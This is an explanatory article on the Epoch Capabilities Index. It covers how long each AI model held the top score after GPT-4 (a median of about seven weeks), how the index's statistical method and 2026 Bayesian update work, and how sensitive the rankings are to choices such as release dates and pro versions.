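# How long AI models hold the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index

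## What did Epoch AI find?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) ranks AI language models by general capability. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, calculates each model's score from its results on many different tests. The model with the highest score at a given date is the leader, and its lead is the number of days between its release and the next leader's. In July 2026, the group published how long each lead had lasted. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. None of the later leaders, up to June 2026, reached 100 days, and their leads typically lasted about seven weeks.

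### Why anyone wants a single scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. Any one benchmark measures only a narrow part of a model's ability, even within a single subject. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on a practice version of an American school mathematics contest but 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

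Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models all score close to 100%. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI says it usually takes one to three years. Saturation makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. A test suited to the older model is too easy for the newer one, and the older model would score near zero on a test hard enough for the newer one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that set out the statistical approach behind the index, points out that the two models often never took the same test.

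The ECI avoids this problem by using the overlaps between models' results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The scale has no maximum, and its numbers are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it uses the data to place every other model relative to those two. GPT-4 scores about 126.

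Epoch AI has worked on questions of this kind since 2022. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director described its mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. Its independence matters because it ranks companies it also works with. Its *For press* page lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among its collaborators, and Google DeepMind paid for the work behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of the larger sums on its *Funders* page come from elsewhere, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization. The ranking leaves fairly little room for favoritism, since Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark statistically instead of setting it by hand, and publishes the scores for anyone to check.

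A more serious reservation is that the index measures performance on benchmarks, which can overstate how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. When these Epoch AI staff tried six models on tasks from their own jobs, the two best averaged 65% of the available marks. The leader on the ECI is therefore the best model at a broad collection of tests, but not necessarily the best one for a week's work.

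### How the count works

The July study, *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model*, is a short piece that Epoch AI published on 2 July 2026. Its author, Jaeho Lee, is a researcher at Epoch AI who was also studying at Brown University, according to the organization's *Jaeho Lee* page. Lee asked which model had the highest ECI score at each point in time and how long it kept the lead.

The scores Lee used are based on more than 50 benchmarks, up from nearly 40 when Epoch AI launched the index in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI runs some of these tests itself and takes other results from model developers and benchmark creators. At the time of the study, the index covered 168 models released from January 2023 onward. Lee measured leads from 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, because data on earlier models are too sparse to give reliable scores.

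A model takes the lead when it scores higher than every model released before it, and it keeps the lead until a later model beats its score. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 with a score of 136.6. Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, but it scored only 134.3, so o1-mini kept the lead. OpenAI released the full o1 on 17 December with a score of 142.7, ending o1-mini's lead after 96 days.

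Lee counts a model as leading only once it has been released. OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, three days into o1's lead, but did not release it until the following April. By then, a Google DeepMind model had already overtaken o1. If Lee had used the publication dates in Epoch AI's table, 5 December for o1 and 20 December for o3, o1 would have led for 15 days instead of 98.

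Lee applied the scores as they stood in mid-2026 to the whole period, so his list shows which models led in hindsight, which can differ from what people believed at the time. He also counted any increase in the top score, however small, as a change in the lead.

### The results

These are the six longest leads in Lee's study. The last column shows the model that ended each lead, based on the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table.

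| Leader | Company | Reached the top | Days | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
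| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

GPT-4's lead was about 3.6 times as long as the second-longest. After that the leads get shorter quickly, and the sixth-longest lasted 58 days.

Lee reported that the median lead after GPT-4, the middle one when ranked by length, was about seven weeks. Based on the release dates in Epoch AI's table, the leads that had ended by June 2026 lasted from 22 to 98 days, with a median of 49. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was a typical leader, holding the lead for 49 days from 5 March to 23 April 2026.

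An ordinary average would have been less representative, because a few long leads can raise it a lot. The six leads in the table average 125 days, which is longer than all of them except GPT-4's. Lee excluded GPT-4 from his seven-week figure, but the remaining leads are also skewed, with three of 84 days or more and most of the others well under 60.

The median is also better suited to a lead that is still running, because calculating an average requires the lead's final length. When Lee published, GPT-5.5 Pro, another OpenAI model, was still in the lead. It was released on 23 April and had already passed 49 days by mid-June, so its lead belonged in the longer half regardless of when it would end.

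The median of about seven weeks doesn't show whether leads shrank, grew or held steady between spring 2024 and spring 2026, because it pools leads from across those two years.

### What "changed hands" gets wrong

Lee counted 17 leading models after GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this slightly differently, reporting that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024.

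Claude 3 Opus is the first of the 17 models in Epoch AI's count, so only 16 took the lead after it. That error is minor. The word "hands" is a bigger problem because it suggests that one company lost the lead to another. As the last column of the table shows, three of the six longest leads ended when OpenAI replaced its own model. For example, o1 overtook o1-mini and GPT-5 overtook o3-pro before any rival had caught up with OpenAI.

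The seven-week figure is how long a *model* stays in the lead. Reading it as how long a *company* stays in the lead exaggerates how often the leading company changes.

Seven weeks is the median, so about half of today's top models held the lead for at least that long, but The Decoder's headline also described them as "barely" lasting seven weeks.

### Two ways to read the chart

The first model to lead the index held the top score far longer than the many that followed. The Decoder offered two explanations. One is that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch, so far ahead that other companies needed most of a year to match it. The other is that competition has since become much fiercer.

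Epoch AI's scores for 2023 support the reading that the 352-day lead was an outlier. Anthropic's Claude 2 arrived four months after GPT-4 and scored about 119, some six points lower. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December, scored about 117. When Claude 3 Opus took the top spot, it led by only one point. If one company's unusual head start fully explains the 352 days, leads of seven weeks may be normal.

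The public index has no scores for models older than 2023, so GPT-4's lead can't be compared with those of its predecessors. Lee thinks earlier leads of similar length are unlikely, but he bases this on provisional, very uncertain scores. Epoch AI's table also has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, the successor that OpenAI previewed in November 2023. If the table had included it with a higher score than GPT-4's, GPT-4's lead would have been 237 days instead of 352.

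The evidence for the competition reading is that most new leaders raised the top score only slightly. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the leading score rose by about 34 points, from 127 to 161. Lee counts 16 models that contributed to that rise, an average of about two points each. Two early exceptions were o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each raised the top score by more than six points, and they held two of the three longest leads. Small gains are easier for the next model to beat, and they are what one would expect when several strong companies release models close together.

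We would expect the same pattern if a single company began releasing improvements every couple of months instead of saving them for one launch. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know which company made each model and how far behind the others were.

The two explanations could both be true, but they imply different things about future leads. If GPT-4 led for a year because OpenAI had made an unusually large jump, another such jump could produce another long lead. If it led because few companies were able to compete at the time, a repeat would require most of today's competitors to fall behind.

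### The lead has moved since

Lee's figures describe the record up to June 2026, when the top scores were already close. In the July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 161.0. Epoch AI had announced the opposite order only weeks earlier, and ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place, 161 to 160. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, so a lead of a few tenths of a point can easily flip. It adds them often, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), mentioned seven new benchmarks for the index on 8 July alone.

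Newer models have since passed both of them. By mid-September the leader was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee and his colleague Alexander Barry put its score at 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra was tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174, five points above the previous high. By the end of the month OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named it and Claude Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index.

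## How does the index turn many test scores into one number?

In data published by Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians. Neither result shows clearly how GPT-4 compared with its rivals, because the first test left little room for higher scores and the second was far too hard. Claude 2, for example, scored 3% on the contest but ranks well below GPT-4 on the index.

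By August 2025, GPT-5 was scoring 87% on the contest, but the same data contain no GSM8K score for it. Models with scores on both tests link the two by showing how much harder one is than the other. For example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the contest.

### The formula

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out a method for using such overlaps. The method adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. A student's score depends on the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, and statisticians can estimate both if enough students take more than one exam.

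The formula for AI models predicts the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b*:

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the model's capability. After rescaling, this number is its ECI score.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
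- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the same formula for the current index. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability, along a curve that flattens near 0% and 100% because scores can't go beyond those limits.

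The index uses a smooth S-shaped curve for convenience. Ho and his co-authors also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well.

Two benchmarks illustrate the effect of the slope. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

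A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% within about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML the same rise takes about 35 points, so the test is useful over a wider range but separates similar models less clearly. Slopes differ partly because some benchmarks have a wider mix of easy and hard questions than others.

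### Comparing two models that never shared a test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one. A third model, released between them, has taken both. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not taken | 73% |

To get from scores to capabilities, we turn the formula around. If *p* is the score, the gap between capability and difficulty is

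$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and that the middle model's capability is 130.

The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 20 points above that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 110. The old model scored 50% on the same test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 110.

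The middle model, rated 130, scores 27% on the hard test. That score puts it 10 points below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 140. The new model scores 73% on the same test, which puts it 10 points above the difficulty, at 150. It is therefore 40 points ahead of the old model, rated 110, although the two have no test in common.

The formula also predicts that if the models had swapped tests, the old model would have scored about 5% on the hard test and the new model about 98% on the easy one. Either test alone would have shown that the new model was better, but not by how much.

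The comparison depends heavily on the middle model. If that model had scored 38% on the hard test instead of 27%, the test's estimated difficulty would have dropped to about 135, and the new model's capability would have dropped five points to about 145, even though its own results hadn't changed. The same thing can happen in a refit, when Epoch AI recalculates the real index.

The example also assumed that the slopes were known. If the hard test's slope were 0.2, the new model would be at 140 instead of 150. Three models and four scores aren't enough to determine the slopes, so the real index needs many models on each benchmark.

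### Fitting every score at once

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and his co-authors, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is under a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test. From these scores, the paper estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

A computer estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, rather than working from one model to the next as in the example. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to make the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores as small as possible, a method known as least squares. A small penalty discouraged extreme values. The calculation took a few seconds.

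The estimates of model capability and test difficulty depend on each other. This may seem circular, but the estimates have to fit all the scores at once, and most combinations of values would predict many of those scores badly.

However, the scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either.

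The paper used WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, setting its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The index uses two models instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In symbols, the conversion is

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 had 2.65 and GPT-4 had 1.60. The conversion puts GPT-4 at 125, close to its index score of about 126.

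A benchmark's difficulty is hardest to estimate when the benchmark is new. If nearly every model fails it, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and his co-authors thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Once stronger models begin to do well on such a benchmark, refitting the index can correct the estimate, which also changes the index scores of models that took the test.

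### Which results count

A model that guesses at random on a test with four options per question scores about 25%. To avoid counting guesses as ability, researchers usually normalize scores by subtracting the guessing rate and stretching what remains to fill the scale from 0% to 100%. A raw score of 25% then becomes 0%, and 40% becomes 20%. Epoch AI normalizes scores before it decides which models have enough data for the index.

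A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index. Scores outside that range don't count toward the four, since they show only that the test was much too hard or too easy for the model. Once a model qualifies, the calculation uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

This is stricter than requiring four tests. A strong model could have results on a dozen benchmarks and still not qualify if it scored above 90% on nine of them. The rule can therefore delay a new top model's score until the model has taken enough difficult tests.

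*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks of any kind. When Ho and his co-authors varied this minimum, most estimates stayed similar, but lowering it gave more models implausibly high or low scores.

Many models can also run in several settings, such as with more or less time to reason. In Epoch AI's published data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME in its standard setting and 78% with a large reasoning budget. Its index scores were 138.1 and 142.5, respectively. When a model had results from several settings, the paper used the best one.

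Taking the best result makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it is less informative about typical use. It also slightly favors models that get more attempts, because the highest of several results often includes some luck.

Ho and his co-authors left out systems built to do well on one benchmark, such as a model combined with specialized software for a coding test. Those systems rarely have results on other benchmarks, and including them could make the underlying model look more capable than it is.

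Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. This helps less when a new model has few independent results, because its score then depends more on what its developer chose to report.

### What a point is worth

Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so an increase from 140 to 150 counts as the same improvement as one from 100 to 110. This follows from the formula, in which each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. The odds are the model's benchmark score divided by the difference between that score and 100%.

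One extra ECI point raises scores by different amounts on different tests. A model scoring around 50% should gain about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. Gains are much smaller near the maximum score, so a model already scoring 95% on ARC-AGI would gain only about 1 percentage point. When two models are one ECI point apart, the stronger one will usually score slightly higher on average but may well lose on several individual tests.

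The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is 7% better than one at 150. The index also doesn't measure speed or price, which can matter more to a user than a few points of capability.

Time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, help make the scale more concrete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for about 85% of the variation.

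On that line, the time horizon doubles with each increase of about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gave a similar figure, about five points, when it launched the index. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, so the conversion is a poor guide to progress in other fields. It also covers only models up to 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

### The 2026 change to a Bayesian model

A point estimate is more useful if we know how far off it could be. For example, Epoch AI has published a 90% uncertainty interval of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and one of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini. The intervals don't overlap, so the data support o1's lead over o1-mini fairly strongly.

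Epoch AI has changed how it calculates these intervals. The error bars in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how far one capability estimate could move before the overall error of the fit grew by 5%. This gives a rough idea of which estimates are uncertain, but the 5% threshold is arbitrary, and the error bars don't correspond to any particular probability.

An Epoch AI analysis of the early index used bootstrapping, in which a computer draws a new dataset at random from the existing scores, repeating some and leaving out others, and fits the formula again. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the results form the interval.

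Bootstrapping works poorly when a model has few results. If a new model has only four scores, bootstrapping can repeat or omit them, but it can't produce the score the model might have got on a fifth test. If the four scores happen to agree, the confidence interval may be narrow even though it is based on so few results. New models at the top of the index often have few results.

Another weakness of least squares was that it treated an error of five percentage points as equally serious whether the expected score was 50% or 98%, even though scores near the ceiling usually vary much less.

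In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) cited better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for switching to a new method.

A Bayesian model starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to estimate which are plausible. According to Epoch AI, capabilities and difficulties start with wide ranges that favor no particular value. The method estimates typical values for slope and noise from all the benchmarks together, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope closer to the typical one. The calculation uses no information about an AI model's developer, release date or computing power.

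The new method also describes how far real scores tend to stray from expected ones. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the noise of benchmark *b*, the typical deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With a noise value of 0.1, real scores typically differ from the expected score by about 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, by 6 when it is 90% and by 2 when it is 99%. Each benchmark has its own noise value, so results on noisier benchmarks have less influence.

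The computer normally produces 4,000 sets of values, called draws. Each draw contains a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise value for every benchmark. Together, the draws represent the range of scales that could plausibly explain the data. A model's ECI score is its average across the draws, and its uncertainty interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of its values.

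The draws also make it simple to compare two models. If one model has the higher capability in 3,000 of the 4,000 draws, it has an estimated 75% probability of being the better model. Lee's list of leaders is based on point estimates, so it does not account for this probability.

Comparing draws is more informative than checking whether two intervals overlap. If two models score 160 and 161, each with an interval of about three points either way, and their errors are unrelated, the higher-scoring model has about a 65% chance of being better. But the two models may have taken most of the same tests. If those tests are harder than Epoch AI estimates, both scores should be higher, and the order stays the same. With a correlation of 0.9 between the models' errors, the probability rises to about 89%, although the intervals are unchanged.

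The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty because every draw gives them the same scores. All other intervals describe a model's position relative to those two. An error in the gap between them matters more for models far above GPT-5. For example, a model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the gap between the anchors were really 10% wider, and the model's distance from GPT-5 stayed the same, its score would fall to about 168. The same error would lower the scores of every other model in that range, so it would hardly affect which one was in the lead.

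The new method models scores with a beta distribution, which can't handle results of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore records a perfect score as 99.9% and a zero as 0.1%. Tim H (2026) objected to this step in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

Under this formula, the choice of cutoff can matter. Suppose a model answers everything correctly on a benchmark with a noise value of 0.1, and we want to know whether its expected score is 90% or 95%. Recording the perfect result as 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes the evidence for 95% over 90% about 16 times stronger. Perfect scores on older tests tend to be most common among strong models, so the cutoff could matter most at the top of the index.

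The intervals can also be too narrow when a model is especially strong in one area, because the method treats the model's deviations from its expected scores on different tests as unrelated. A model that does better than expected on one coding test will often do so on others, so five coding tests provide less independent evidence of general capability than the calculation assumes.

### Can one number describe a model?

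Models are good at different things, and a single score hides those differences. Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the single number is over-simplified but argues that it is still very useful. The best evidence is how well it predicts results on individual benchmarks. It explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

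Ho and his co-authors saw some of the prediction errors as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image-based geography test, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted, while several Claude models did worse.

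They also cited an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the main patterns in much the same data and found two that explained most of the variation. One was close to the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

These findings support using one number to compare models from different years. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are more than 20 points apart, and strength in coding or images alone is unlikely to account for a gap that large. But two leading models released a few weeks apart may differ by only a point or two, so the mix of benchmarks could determine which ranks first.

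In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and his co-authors tested how much the choice of benchmarks affected their results by randomly removing some and fitting the formula again. Over 100 trials, the estimated annual improvement in capability had a median of 0.54 on the paper's scale, almost the same as the main estimate of 0.55, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64. This suggests that the estimated pace of progress doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. However, the top two models could change places in many of those trials without affecting the pace much.

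The paper also looked for signs that developers were training models to do well on particular tests. It compared results on benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with results on those that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so this could be chance. If every developer benefited equally, the ranking would stay the same. But if only one company had a three-point advantage, that would be larger than the average gain from one leader to the next, which was about two points from 2024 to 2026.

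Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which readers can use if they care mainly about one of those fields. The *Overview* page links to the public code, so readers who disagree with the choice of benchmarks can run the calculation with different ones.

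How researchers group questions into benchmarks can affect a model's score on the index. The index uses one overall score per benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. If the creators of a coding benchmark split it into two equally difficult halves and published a score for each, its questions would count roughly twice as much. A model that was good at coding could then rise in the index without answering any more questions correctly.

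## Which models have led since GPT-4, and for how long?

By June 2026, 16 models had taken the lead after GPT-4, based on applying Lee's rule for picking leaders to the table Epoch AI published with his study. Fifteen of those leads had ended by then, after a median of 49 days. At least three more models have taken the lead since, and the median is still about seven weeks.

### The leaders up to June 2026

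The jump is the number of points by which each model beat the previous leader.

| Leader | Company | Released | Score | Jump | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | – | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.0 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 0.7 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
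| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.2 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 148.0 | 0.9 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 61 |
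| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 2.1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 | still leading |

The GPT-4 in the top row is the original version from March 2023. OpenAI's update that June scored four points lower, at 121.7, so it did not extend the lead.

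The July table had no score for the first GPT-4 Turbo, a model that could have ended GPT-4's lead early. Epoch AI has since scored it, and in data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 Turbo has 126.0, just below GPT-4's 126.2. GPT-4's lead therefore still lasted 352 days.

The same September data contain all 16 later leaders in the same order, although the refit changed many of their scores by a few tenths of a point.

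Three models took the lead in the spring of 2024, each by about one point, and each kept it for 34 to 40 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's margin was no bigger, but it led for 84 days. Two models came close to its score that summer. Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 129.0, and an August update of GPT-4o scored 129.1. If either had scored slightly higher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead would have been about as short as the previous three leads.

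The two largest jumps, by o1-mini and o1, account for 12.7 of the 35.5 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, 69 days after o1 took the lead, and scored 141.8, less than a point below o1. With one more point, it would have taken the lead a month before o1 actually lost it.

GPT-5 Pro made the smallest jump, of about half a point, and led for 42 days. Gemini 3 Pro made a jump six times as large but led for only 23 days, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Except for the two early reasoning models, the size of a jump is a poor guide to how long the lead will last, and the timing of the next strong release matters more.

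### How much depends on the "pro" models

Five of the 16 leaders are "pro" versions of standard OpenAI models. Epoch AI's table describes o3-pro, for example, as an enhanced version of o3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day as their standard versions, and o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro about two months after theirs.

One could reasonably treat a pro version as a setting of the same model and leave it out. Without o3-pro, o3 would have led for 113 days, until GPT-5 came out. This assumes that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, doesn't count as overtaking o3, since both score 147.10 in the table. Without GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days.

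Other leads would have been shorter. Claude Opus 4.7, which never led in the full list, would have narrowly passed the standard GPT-5.4 on 16 April 2026 and lost the lead to GPT-5.5 a week later. The median lead up to Claude Fable 5's release in June would have been 42 days.

The claim that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days depends on counting pro versions separately. If they aren't counted separately, the median lead falls by only a week, because the two very long leads and the very short one largely offset each other.

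### Where the seven weeks come from

The 15 completed leads lasted 22, 23, 28, 34, 38, 40, 42, 49, 55, 56, 58, 61, 84, 96 and 98 days. The median was GPT-5.4 Pro's lead of 49 days.

Including GPT-5.5 Pro's unfinished lead raises the median slightly. The newest model in the July table came out on 16 June, 54 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. If we count the lead as 54 days, there are 16 leads and the median is 51.5 days, halfway between 49 and 54. If the lead lasts longer, the median would be 52 days. These medians are close to Lee's "about seven weeks".

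A cut-off in mid-June would also explain why GPT-5.5 Pro is missing from Lee's list of the six longest leads. By 2 July, when Epoch AI published the study, the model had led for 70 days, long enough to rank fifth. With the mid-June cut-off, its lead would be 54 days, just short of o3-pro's 58.

Leads didn't get steadily shorter over these two years. The first three after GPT-4 were short, the next three were the longest, and the nine from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro ranged from 22 to 61 days, with a median of 49. Three-month leads disappeared after March 2025.

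Long leads cover more days than short ones, so a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long lead. The median therefore describes a typical lead better than it predicts how long today's leader will have led in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1 held only three of the 15 completed leads, but those three cover 278 of the 784 days between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro. Averaged over every day in that period, the leader's full lead was 63 days, with about 31 days remaining.

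### Lee's seventeenth leader

Lee counted 17 leaders after GPT-4, one more than the table yields. He named only a few of them, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

He may have counted two models released on the same day. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Both beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.7. A program that reads the list one row at a time, with Claude Opus 4.6 first, would record both as leaders and give Claude Opus 4.6 a lead of zero days. That would make 17 leaders, with a median lead of exactly 49 days.

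This is plausible, but it depends partly on chance. On five other dates, OpenAI released two models that both beat the existing leader, such as o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. A program that counted both models each time would find 22 leaders. To get 17, it would have to count only one of the six extra models.

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is another candidate. It scores above GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's September data, and counting it gives exactly 17 leaders without any special treatment of same-day releases. But Lee names GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader, so for this explanation to hold, his count would have to come from an earlier version of the scores, in which Claude Fable 5 was ahead.

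Lee could also have included GPT-4 by mistake, since the list has 17 entries with it. If his median had included GPT-4 too, it would have been 54 or 55 days, which is closer to eight weeks than seven.

The Claude Fable 5 explanation seems at least as likely as the same-day explanation. Choosing between them hardly affects the result, because adding Claude Fable 5 would make the median completed lead 48 days.

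### Which day counts as the release?

Moving one release date by several days can noticeably change a lead of a few weeks. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, which matches the date in the model's technical name, "claude-3-opus-20240229", but lists its publication date as 4 March in the same table. With the later date, GPT-4 would have led for 356 days and Claude 3 Opus for 36.

Epoch AI doesn't always take a model's release date from its technical name. Claude Opus 4.5 has 1 November 2025 in its name, but the table lists its release as 24 November, its publication date. The February date for Claude 3 Opus therefore looks like a small inconsistency.

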